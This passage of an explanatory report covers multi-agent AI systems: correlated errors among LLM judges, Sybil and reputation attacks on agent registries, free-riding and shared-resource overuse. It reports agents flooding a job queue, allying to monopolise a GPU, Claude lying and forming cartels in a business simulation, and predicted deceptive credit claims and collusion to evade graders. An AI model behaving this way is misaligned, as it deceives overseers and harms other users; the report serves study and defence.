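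Sharing a developer made little difference. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 other tasks, while the other leading models averaged 0.90 with one another. That study measured how far responses deviated, not whether they were right or wrong, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an operator can't assume that two models found to be independent on one task will be independent on another.

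The problem persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The table gives the results on the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation r | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 | 93.3% |
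| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 of 3 | 88.2% |
| All six of these frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 of 6 | 90.0% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 of 5 | 70.5% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of votes, because strong and weak models made very different errors. But the eleven models together were slightly less accurate than the three best, since independent votes help little if they are often wrong. On a second set of questions, where the frontier models did much worse, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

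The figure of 0.56 is uncertain because each of those three judges made only about 30 errors. Some of these may be mistakes in the reference answers, which would make every good judge appear wrong on the same questions. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the reference answers barely changed the correlation among small models, but such mistakes could matter more for accurate models, which make few errors of their own.

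The formula can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. When Hossain and colleagues altered reference answers to concentrate errors in a subgroup of judges, the effective number of votes appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0 while the panel's decisions became less reliable. An operator therefore needs to check both the average correlation and the majority's accuracy on questions with known answers.

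Mixing models helps most when it replaces identical copies. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave copies of a small Qwen model the same exam questions. Before any discussion, their agreement on difficult multiple-choice questions was about 0.97, on a scale where 1 means all answers match. If errors were correlated to the same degree, a thousand copies would be equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. On arithmetic problems, where agents can make many different mistakes, agreement was 0.51.

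Bertalanič and Fortuna then had the agents debate, which raised agreement on the arithmetic problems to 0.78. However many copies took part, their answers were never more varied than those of about 1.2 independent agents on the multiple-choice questions or 1.8 on arithmetic. Combining Qwen, Llama and Ministral models in equal numbers raised these limits to about 1.9 and 2.9.

How differently two models behave is a better guide to whether they share errors than who developed them. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of models' responses with file-compression software, which saves more space when two texts have patterns in common. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as many shared errors above chance as the pairs that differed least. The relationship was modest, but comparing the meanings of the responses did not distinguish the pairs at all. *Do More Roles or Larger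 Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly found that a fact-checker from another model family did not share fewer errors with the model it was checking against. It attributes the useful differences to pairing a model reluctant to decide with a decisive one.

Correlated decisions can also do harm when they aren't combined in a vote. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of that difference is legitimate, because a badly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere. But if the models misjudge an applicant in the same way, applying to another firm won't correct the mistake.

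### Different contexts and useful similarity

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than agents in these tests, because they will have different histories and will not all run Claude. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. Varied histories should help most with choices that have no right answer, such as what to build or what to call a branch, because an agent's earlier work can easily change what it chooses.

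Differences in instructions, tools and experience may help less with mistakes that come from the model itself. When Kohli reworded the instructions or reversed the order of the possible answers, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9. But rewording instructions is a much smaller change than months of work for a different firm with different tools. Tieman and Markou argue for comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory, tools and past interactions, but their experiment used models without tools or other agent software.

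Agents with different histories can still encounter the same misleading information. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), warns that one feature of a shared codebase or popular website could make many agents misbehave at once. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from another family. This is sensible because a copy of the agents' own model is the most likely to miss the same errors. The operator should also test whether the new model catches different ones.

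Similarity has benefits too, because agents that think alike can predict one another easily. Hammond and colleagues' driving models lost this advantage after learning incompatible rules. Two agents that need to find each other's work without exchanging messages would benefit if both chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop", though choosing the same name causes trouble when they need separate branches. Reid and colleagues add that using one model makes agents easier to maintain.

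Similarity could have helped the agents in the prisoner's dilemma. Players that always make the same choice either all cooperate or all defect, so a player that knows the others will choose as it does would do better to cooperate. Anthropic's agents still defected, which suggests that similarity helps only if agents recognise it and act on it.

The ten firms can get much of this predictability by writing file formats and naming rules into their protocol, and still use different models to check repairs. They can also have a checker run the repaired program, because whether it crashes does not depend on which model checks it. But if the same model wrote the repair and the test, both may miss the same case.

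## Identity checks and reputation

The ten firms' task board lets anyone add any name. The firms could make it safer by limiting how many names one operator can hold. They could also keep a record of how each name behaves, so that a cheat loses future work, but this deters cheating only if a cheat can't easily drop its name and take another.

### Cheating and starting again

Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. Suppose a repair pays $30 and an honest agent spends $10 on model use to do it, which leaves $20. A cheat posts a sham repair, spends nothing and keeps all $30. The checkers discover the sham a day later, and that name never gets paid work again. An operator limited to one name would gain an extra $10 once but give up $20 on every future task. If new names are free, the operator can take another name and cheat again.

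A fee for each new name makes whitewashing less profitable. A cheat that needs a new name for every task earns $30 minus the fee per task, so a $10 fee removes the extra gain from cheating. If the checkers catch half of the shams, each name lasts two tasks on average, and the fee has to be $20. In general, the fee must be at least g/q, where g is the extra gain from cheating once and q is the chance of being caught.

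The group could do the same without a fee by paying $10 less for the first repair under each name. If the checkers catch every sham, every repair a cheat makes is the first under a new name, so it earns $20, no more than an established honest agent. But an honest newcomer earns only $10 on its first repair, although it has done nothing wrong.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large group whose members meet random partners, eventually leave, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. It proves that no equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone, sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which established members treat newcomers poorly. The paper describes this as newcomers having to "pay their dues". A group could instead trust all newcomers and threaten to stop cooperating for good after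 the first betrayal, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

Distrust also harms established members, who miss useful dealings with honest newcomers. An entry fee lets the group trust newcomers immediately, but Friedman and Resnick point out that it excludes participants with little to gain. For example, a firm that expects to make $8 from one small repair will not pay $10 to join.

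A fee high enough to deter sham repairs may still be too low to protect a vote. An operator with one of the ten names needs nine more to win every vote alone, which costs $90 at $10 each. If getting a harmful repair into the program is worth $1,000 to the operator, the fee would have to be more than $111 per name to deter this.

### Charging computation, money or skill

The group could require newcomers to do computing work instead of paying money, as in the puzzles that Douceur considered. Honest participants usually have to keep solving such puzzles even when nobody is attacking. Gupta, Saia and Young (2019), in *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses*, designed a procedure that requires little work when there is no attack. Each newcomer solves a puzzle, and everyone solves another after a large enough share of the membership has changed. Participants who don't solve it lose their membership.

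Honest participants together spend at most J + √(T(J + 1)) per unit of time, up to a constant factor, where J is the rate at which honest participants join and T is the attacker's spending rate. If three honest participants join each hour, the formula gives 3 units per hour when nobody attacks and 203 when an attacker spends 10,000 units per hour.

The guarantee holds only if messages reach all honest participants within a known time and the attacker has no more than one eighteenth of all the computing power. If the attacker has one ordinary computer, there must be at least 17 honest ones like it. The ten firms' agents are too few unless their computers are much more powerful than the attacker's.

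A deposit costs honest participants less than a fee because they get it back when they leave. The group can also require a larger deposit for more valuable work. This helps against what Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal, where an agent builds up trust and then cheats when the stakes are highest. But somebody has to decide who cheated before the group can keep a deposit. If each name on the board gets a vote, an attacker with enough false names could confiscate honest agents' deposits.

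A network can also require newcomers to demonstrate skill. In *Fortytwo*, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) describe their company's network of AI models that answer questions and rank one another's answers. A new participant has to pass tests in the subjects it claims to handle, and must put its reputation at risk before it can rank answers. The tests take computing time and keep out incompetent participants. However, an operator with one good model can pass them under many names, and an honest operator with a small, specialised model may fail.

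### Following links of trust

An attacker can create any number of names and link them to one another, but can link them to the rest of the group only if honest participants cooperate. SybilGuard, a defence that Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2006, relies on this limit. It follows random paths through a network of trust, and a participant accepts another if their paths cross. The defence works only if the honest part of the network is well connected and has few links to the attacker's part.

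Suppose each step of a path that starts at agent 4 has a 2% chance of crossing into the attacker's part of the network. A ten-step path then stays among honest participants about 82% of the time. Adding a thousand false names behind the same links doesn't change that figure. SybilLimit, a successor to SybilGuard, reduced the number of false names that each link to the attacker could let in.

*AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar idea to payments between agents. Honest agents give each trust link a limited capacity, and creating false names does not increase the total capacity an attacker receives from them. If that total is $50, five hundred false names must share it. Under the personal trust scores described earlier, each name could receive the full $50.

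These defences require honest participants to form links before others accept them, so a genuine newcomer may look like a false name. Gupta and colleagues add that information about social links is often unavailable. The defences also fail if links are easy to get. This is a particular danger with AI agents, since many of AE Studio's coding agents signed up to a forum of strangers unprompted. A link that two firms establish by contract is much better evidence than one their agents form on their own.

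### People, operators and agents

The most direct defence is for an authority to check each applicant before admitting it. The ten firms could appoint one of themselves to check every applicant against the company register. Honest applicants would have to provide documents and wait for a decision. The check fails if the authority is careless or corrupt, or if somebody steals its signing key.

When participants are people, the authority can issue a proof of personhood, a credential that each person can obtain only once. Reid and colleagues compare this to how some services verify new users by an official document, phone number or credit card. They warn that such checks are hard to do at a large scale.

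A limit of one identity per person works for an election, but a limit of one agent per person would prohibit ordinary uses. A person may want one agent for shopping and another for work, and a company may have good reason to run 45 agents that look for security flaws. If one personhood credential can instead cover any number of agents, the rest of the group has to know which agents share it.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend visibly binding every agent to an accountable operator. Each operator would have one vote on the task board, however many agents it ran, so an attacker could not gain votes by adding agents. A company could still use 45 agents to do the work. The rating system could also ignore praise between agents of the same operator.

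An attacker can get around identity checks by setting up shell companies. If registering one costs $100, nine extra votes cost $900, which is less than the $1,000 the harmful repair is worth. An attacker can also rent credentials from people who don't intend to use them. Each credential then belongs to a real, separate person, but one operator makes all the decisions. However, the attacker then depends on many people who could report the arrangement.

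Counting operators also doesn't help when somebody takes over a genuine agent. The agent still has valid credentials, and others will blame its operator for what the attacker does. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. It points out that a secret key shows only that someone has the key, not who is operating the agent or which program it is running. In the paper's prototype, the agent checks its user's biometric data, a public ledger records which user the agent belongs to, and a cryptographic proof shows that the agent is running the registered program.

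Checking that an agent is running its registered program would expose anyone who swapped in a different one. It would not detect an agent that follows hostile instructions on a web page, because the registered program would be running as designed.

It can also be unclear who counts as the operator. Nookplot, a platform that registers agents on a public ledger, received 6,975 agent identities through one account and transferred 6,909 of them to different accounts. A system that used only the original registrations would attribute thousands of these identities to one operator.

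### Agent identity standards in 2026

Several proposals extend the methods people already use to log in to websites. The OAuth 2.0 protocol lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending both so that users can delegate authority to agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) specifies standard ways to state an agent's identity, show the chain of people and agents that passed authority to it, and supply evidence about its software.

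An agent that buys things or offers services needs a detailed identity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that this identity should connect the agent's operator, network address, software version, authority to spend money, permitted tasks and past behaviour. These details would help a seller decide whether to trust a particular agent, but they would not show whether another agent, registered through a different account, had the same operator.

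Reid and colleagues judged in August 2026 that the technical standards for decentralised identity were mature, but that no widely trusted organisation issued credentials to agents. They compare this to the situation of websites before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates browsers use to check secure connections. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to the agents they host, but people who run agents on their own computers have no equivalent issuer.

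Cancelling an agent's credential is also hard without a central service that everyone consults. Decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, as Reid and colleagues note, drawing on *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation. A stolen credential that lasts an hour can do less damage than one that lasts a year. But an agent that runs for months would need thousands of hourly renewals, and would lose access if the issuer went offline for long.

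### A public registry and its reviews

The most complete evidence on an open registry comes from ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026. Anyone can register an agent in its identity registry and review other people's agents in its reputation registry. A third registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found no meaningful use of it.

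*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected the identity and reputation records on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
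| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing those from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many working agents exist. The reviews are also easy to manipulate, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and reviewers can enter almost any number. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, so one review of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

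Restricting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent such extreme reviews, but an attacker could still post several perfect scores. Raising an average from m to a target t takes at least n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect scores, where n is the number of existing reviews. An agent with four reviews averaging 80 would need four perfect scores to reach 90. Among agents that reviewers seemed to rate on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed only one perfect score to reach 90.

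ERC-8004 prevents an owner's registered account from reviewing the owner's agents, but the owner can open another account, put a little money in it and post a review from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for such reviews by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source.

This kind of statistical detection doesn't burden honest participants unless it flags them by mistake. A shared source of money suggests that one operator controls the accounts but does not prove it, since a platform might fund many unrelated customers. The reviews strengthen the researchers' suspicion of common control, because the largest groups of accounts with shared funding moved through many agents, giving the same scores and labels. On BNB Smart Chain, only 76 reviewers posted all 29,444 reviews. The exact percentages of Sybils are uncertain,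 but these reviews are clearly poor evidence of independent opinion.

An attacker that knows about the method can fund each account from a different source and vary its reviews. This makes the attack harder to detect but also more expensive.

The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend people to rely on the plain average. The specification warns that false names can distort it and expects other services to filter the reviews, but the wider system of reviewer reputations it envisages does not yet exist. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money. The amounts at stake were small. The median agent on Base, among those whose payments they could trace, had received $0.70, though that is still about 259 times the cost of a false review.

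Recommended safeguards include using the median review score, which one extreme score cannot move far, limiting each operator's influence, and requiring every review to refer to a real payment or completed task. Evidence of payment would offer limited protection, because an operator can pay its own agent from a false account and get the money back, losing only the transaction fees. A cap on each operator's influence would still be necessary.

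ERC-8004 identities are also transferable, and their reviews stay attached, so a dishonest operator could buy an identity with a good record. A reputation system needs to show when an identity changes owner, and probably give less weight to reviews from before the transfer.

### Praise and popularity

Reputation can work well among language-model agents when their names are fixed. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 agents running GPT-4o mini in three situations where each agent could gain at the others' expense. After an encounter, an agent described and scored its partner, could gossip to others about that partner, and decided whether to deal with it again.

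The reputation system raised the rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma from 9% to 93%, participation in a voluntary energy-saving programme from 19% to 85%, and the success rate of investments from 17% to 98%. Removing only the gossip lowered the rates to 90%, 81% and 96%, so most of the benefit came from what agents learned directly from their partners. In an open registry, most agents will be strangers and will depend much more on what others report.

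About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving programme was positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who tend to share more negative gossip. If agents avoid criticising others, their reports can hide bad work. Suppose an agent serves seven clients well and three badly. If all seven satisfied clients report but only one of the other three does, 88% of the reports will be positive, although only 70% of the clients were served well.

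The experiment does not show how large this bias is. Because most agents were taking part in the energy-saving programme, much of the praise may have been accurate. A better test would have agents report on partners that the researchers knew had behaved badly.

Still, Reid and colleagues treat the bias as a serious risk. They say a reputation system for agents must resist Sybil attacks, and must also encourage negative reports and be open to audit. In August 2026 they concluded that no deployed system met either requirement. Their first criticism has stronger support, from the low price of false reviews on ERC-8004, than their second, which Ren and colleagues' single experiment supports. Paying agents to report bad work could also encourage false complaints about rivals, so any reward should depend on evidence.

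A reputation system can also favour popular agents over better ones. On the task board, highly rated agents get the paid repairs first, which gives them more chances to earn ratings, while an equally good newcomer gets none. Reid and colleagues call this reputation capture. They suggest limiting the reputation an agent can accumulate, redistributing it or occasionally resetting it. The board could also assign a few low-risk tasks at random to let new agents show what they can do.

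Larin and colleagues' network has a related problem, because a participant's influence depends partly on how well it agrees with the consensus. Suppose an agent's new reputation is 90% of its old reputation plus 10% of its latest score. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 rises to 0.82 if it agrees with the group and scores 1, and falls to 0.72 if it disagrees and scores 0. If most agents share a mistake, the few that are right lose influence, and the group becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. Testing agents on questions with known answers helps prevent this if the agents cannot tell which questions are tests.

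### Privacy, exclusion and power

Binding agents to operators could reveal what people buy, whom they deal with and what they say. This is a strong objection to putting an operator's legal name on every agent, but a reputation system requires only a name that the operator cannot easily replace. Moore (2018) distinguishes how durable an identity is from whether it connects a person's activities in different places. A firm could have one permanent pseudonym on the task board and an unrelated one in a marketplace. Users of each could hold the firm responsible for its conduct there without learning what it does in the other.

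Friedman and Resnick described how to use standard encryption to issue free pseudonyms that people cannot replace. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines verified pseudonyms as a remedy for abuse by people who use disposable online identities. Lin and colleagues propose cryptographic proofs that confirm a fact about someone, such as being over 18, without revealing the underlying document. These methods protect privacy better than public registration, though patterns of behaviour may still reveal who is behind a pseudonym.

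Identity checks also exclude people without accepted documents, and fees and deposits exclude people who can't afford them. A group can reduce this harm by matching its requirements to the risk of each action. The maintenance board could let anyone suggest a repair, but require a verified operator or a deposit before an agent votes or receives payment. Newcomers would still have less influence than established members, but they could take part.

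An organisation that issues credentials can also abuse its position by denying them to rivals or critics. With several issuers, no single one could exclude an operator from the group. But an operator could then obtain a credential from each of five issuers and appear as five operators. The issuers could stop this by comparing records, but they would need safeguards to avoid creating the central database that privacy advocates wanted to prevent.

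## Free-riding and overuse of shared resources

Suppose the ten firms solve their identity problem, so that every agent on the task board belongs to a known operator and each operator has one vote. Each firm would still gain by leaving the other nine to check repairs.

### The public goods game

Economists study this problem with a public goods game. Four agents each hold 10 units and decide how many to put into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including any agent that gave nothing. The table shows the results when every agent gives either everything or nothing.

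| Agents that contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

In a simple public goods game, four agents each start with 10 units, and whatever they contribute to a common pool is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among them. An agent gets back only 0.4 of each unit it contributes, so withholding all 10 units leaves it 6 units better off than contributing them, whatever the others do. If all four withhold, however, each ends with 10 units instead of the 16 it would have if everyone contributed fully. This conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of agents. With the same multiplier, the incentive to withhold is stronger in larger groups, since a contributor in a group of ten gets back only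 0.16 of each unit.

An agent that withholds its units to gain those 6 is free-riding. But a missing contribution, like agent 7's missing message, can also result from an empty budget or a misunderstanding of the task.

When an agent doesn't do its share of the checking, the other agents can often find out why by changing its situation. A larger budget will get it working again if its budget was too small for the work, and a clearer instruction will correct it if it misunderstood the original one. If it starts checking only when a check earns a fee, it was probably free-riding.

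Overuse means taking too much of a shared resource, whereas free-riding means contributing too little. When one firm uses a sound accounting program, the other nine can still use it just as much. But if a test server has 20 free hours a day, every hour agent 7 takes is unavailable to the other agents. Agent 7 could do its full share of the checking and still leave the others without a server.

### What happened in file sharing

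Free-riding was a problem on peer-to-peer networks long before it was one among AI agents. Gnutella let users download files from one another's computers, with no central server and no record of who contributed. Adar and Huberman (*Free riding on Gnutella*, 2000) sampled Gnutella messages for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files, and that the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses to searches.

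About 63% of the computers that offered files never answered a search, probably because they had nothing that other people wanted. Older bulletin-board services had required users to upload something before they could download, and some users met the requirement with bad artwork or random text. If the ten firms required five checks a week from each agent, an agent could similarly meet the requirement by approving five repairs without reading them.

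Adar and Huberman warned that free-riding also makes a network fragile. The few computers that contribute become overloaded, and because the network relies on them much as it would on central servers, an opponent could cripple it by suing their owners.

BitTorrent gives people a reason to contribute while they download. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) explains that the protocol splits a file into pieces, typically a quarter of a megabyte each, which downloaders exchange with one another. By default, each computer uploads to four others, favouring those that have recently sent it data fastest. It revises its choice every ten seconds, so a computer that stops uploading soon loses its place among the four.

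A newcomer has no pieces to offer, so a strict version of this rule would shut it out. Each computer therefore gives one free slot to a partner that hasn't earned it, and changes that partner every 30 seconds. Cohen compares this to cooperating on the first move of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The free slot also helps a computer find partners faster than its current ones.

The free slot also lets free-riders in. *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, by Locher and colleagues, presented BitThief, a program that downloads entire files without contributing any real data. BitThief keeps requesting more computers' addresses, because every new contact may give it a free slot. Suppose each computer has 50 contacts and offers its slot to all of them in turn. A program with 50 contacts then holds one free slot on average, and one with 500 holds ten. BitThief achieved high speeds even when no computer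 in the group had the complete file.

A second program, BitTyrant, did upload, but no more than it had to. A computer gets data back from a partner by sending data faster than its rivals, and sending any faster than that gains it nothing. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues estimated in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* that a computer sending 100 kilobytes per second to each partner could cut this to 15 and lower its chance of getting data back by only 1%. A further cut to 10 would lower the chance by roughly 40%.

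BitTyrant, a BitTorrent client, looks for the lowest upload rate that will keep each partner sending it data. If a partner keeps sending for three rounds, BitTyrant sends it 10% less. If the partner sends nothing back, BitTyrant sends it 20% more. It uses the bandwidth it saves to upload to additional partners. Piatek and colleagues tested BitTyrant on 114 real groups of downloaders, alongside a standard client with the same upload limit. In the median case, BitTyrant downloaded 1.72 times as fast.

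In a test with 350 computers, downloads became faster when all of them ran BitTyrant and still uploaded as much as they could, because fast computers found suitable partners sooner. When fast computers uploaded only as much as helped them, the average download time for a slow computer rose from 314 to 733 seconds. For computers with an upload capacity of 100 kilobytes per second, it rose from 108 to 190 seconds. Each user still had a reason to upload less, as in the public goods game.

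*BitTorrent is an Auction* argues that BitTorrent clients give their upload slots to the peers that offer the most bandwidth in return, and that people had mistaken this auction for tit-for-tat, in which a participant returns what its partner gave. A sensible peer therefore offers only just enough bandwidth to win a slot, as the BitTyrant client does.

Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well mainly because most people ran the standard software and didn't try to cheat. Much of its speed depended on a minority of fast computers that uploaded more data than they needed to.

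Reciprocity also requires each side to keep needing something from the other. BitTorrent users often leave once they have the file. On the task board, agent 2 may need a check today from an agent that will have no repair of its own for a month.

### Language models with something to share

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues published in 2024, tested whether language-model agents would overuse a shared resource. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the agents can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake holds 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, when the agents catch all the remaining fish. Each agent catches 32 tonnes in total, compared with 120 in a year at 10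 tonnes a month.

Most of the models exhausted the stock, and even the best one preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when the experimenters had them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Those models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the effect of a small change in instructions is still notable.

More reasoning did not reliably increase cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had models play a repeated public goods game in which agents could join a group with punishments. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, struggled to cooperate, while some conventional models consistently did so. This may be because a model that works through the payoffs is more likely to notice that it gains by withholding its contribution. The same reasoning could also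 reveal the long-term value of cooperation, so the result may not hold for later models.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, varied both the instructions and the rewards. Three agents shared a three-step project, and each could claim only one step. The project succeeded if each step had its own agent within five rounds. In the instructions, the researchers described the agents as reward-seeking but also asked them to consider the whole system's interests. The researchers ran each version three times.

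| Reward per unit of time for the three steps | Did the instructions state that an unclaimed step meant failure? | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25, 2 and 1 | No | 2 of 3 |
| 0.67, 1 and 1.5 | No | 1 of 3 |
| 1.25, 2 and 1 | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 0.67, 1 and 1.5 | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| 1.25, 2 and 0.25 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| 1.25, 0.25 and 0.25 | Yes | 3 of 3 |

In the versions with very badly paid steps, agents put off claiming those steps in the hope that another agent would, even though they knew the project would fail if none did. Telling them this reduced failures from three in six runs to one in six when the rewards were similar, but five in six runs still failed when some steps paid very little. Three runs per version are too few to measure either effect precisely. The instructions also described the agents as reward-seeking, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave without that description.

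The gap between the best and worst pay can't fully explain the failures, because it was 1 in both the third version, where only one run failed, and the last, where every run did. The number of badly paid steps probably mattered more, since two agents had to accept such a step in the last version.

### Who gets the cheap computing time

In another experiment, Huang, Jiang and colleagues had agents A, B and C share one graphics processor. Each agent had a job with a 6-hour first stage and a 4-hour second stage. The first 20 hours on the processor cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent started with $180, just enough for the first stage at the lower price, and received $500 for completing it. It could then afford the second stage at the lower price ($120) but not at the higher price ($600).

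The queue began in the order A, B, C. An agent that finished a stage went to the back and could vouch for one other agent, which then moved to the front. In four of six trials, A vouched for C after its own first stage. A never vouched for B, which was already next in line. In several records, A described C as an ally, and C often vouched for A in return, with a similar explanation: "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance."

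When vouching was free, the processor tended to run A, C, A, C. Those four stages took all 20 cheap hours, so the alliance of A and C completed two jobs, the most that time allows, and B never finished its job. The paper calls this monopolisation, and B did lose. But the ordinary queue would have been worse in one respect. No agent would have finished, because the three first stages take 18 hours and leave too little cheap time for any second stage.

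When the researchers charged $80 for vouching, the alliance did not last, and only A completed both stages. The fee reduced monopolisation but apparently also the number of finished jobs. A group that wants to prevent overuse therefore has to decide whether total output or equal access matters more.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues report that agents in these experiments sometimes kept exploiting one another after being warned to behave fairly, as long as they still benefited and nothing in the environment stopped them.

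### The flooded job queue

Anthropic saw much heavier overuse when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they quickly set up background programs that each contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Even a few agents could cause this, since ten such programs would make 2.4 million requests in a little over two hours.

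An agent with no wish to outdo anyone could have behaved this way, though it looks selfish because constant requests make it harder for the others to get a turn. Asking took almost no effort, and if a free place went to whichever request arrived next, an agent that asked once a minute would rarely get one. The agents also had no channel through which to agree on a limit, so constant asking broke no agreement.

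Computers that share a communication channel commonly handle this situation by waiting after a failed attempt and doubling the wait after each further failure. An agent that started with a one-second wait would make its tenth attempt after about eight and a half minutes. An agent sending 30 requests a second would make more than 15,000 attempts in that time.

To test whether the agents were selfish, an experimenter could give them this rule and see whether any of them secretly shortened its waits. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules, though this remedy is untested. It says success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives, and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Communication may not be enough, since the agents that all defected at once in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma could also communicate. In the job queue, though, the lack of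 rules is enough to explain what happened.

The two figures also don't measure how much work the flood prevented. That depends on how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had taken turns, which Anthropic does not report.

### Credit for joint work

Agents get their objectives from training as well as instructions. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to a high reward more likely. When several agents work on one task, the developer has to decide how much of the reward each agent deserves, which is known as the credit-assignment problem.

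Suppose a successful repair is worth 4 units, which the developer splits equally among four agents. Agent 4's effort raises the chance of success from 80% to 90%. On average, this adds 0.4 units for the group but only 0.1 for agent 4. If the developer deducts 0.15 units for the computing this effort uses, agent 4 earns an average of 0.75 by working and 0.80 by idling. Training would gradually teach it to idle, even if it never reasoned about free-riding.

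Agent 4 would have a reason to work if it received the full 0.4 units. However, the developer would need to know how often the group would have succeeded without it, which could mean running the task many more times. The method also fails when two agents perform the same essential check. If either would have caught the fault alone, removing one makes no difference, so neither appears to have contributed.

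Having a grader read the records and estimate who did what takes fewer resources, but it rewards agents for how much they appear to contribute. Anderson expects this to encourage free-riding, exaggerated or deceptive claims of credit, and attempts to disguise work so that others can't claim it. For example, agents doing research in a shared repository could make their own changes hard for other agents to understand.

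Adding a second grader would not necessarily help. If misleading claims earn a high reward when they go undetected, training favours the ones the grader misses. Anderson warns that agents could even learn to collude to avoid detection by the grader.

These are predictions, and Anderson describes no training run in which they came true. He notes that public information about laboratories' multi-agent training covers only subagents, which work under an orchestrator. The closest evidence that training can make agents treat others badly comes from Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Its training had included business tasks and resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Because that training prepared agents to compete, the result does not show what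 they would learn from rewards for shared work.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues observed an agent with no special training distorting information to improve its own score. Two agents explored a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points. Agent 1 knew the values and had to report them to agent 2, which chose its square first. Their instructions were to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

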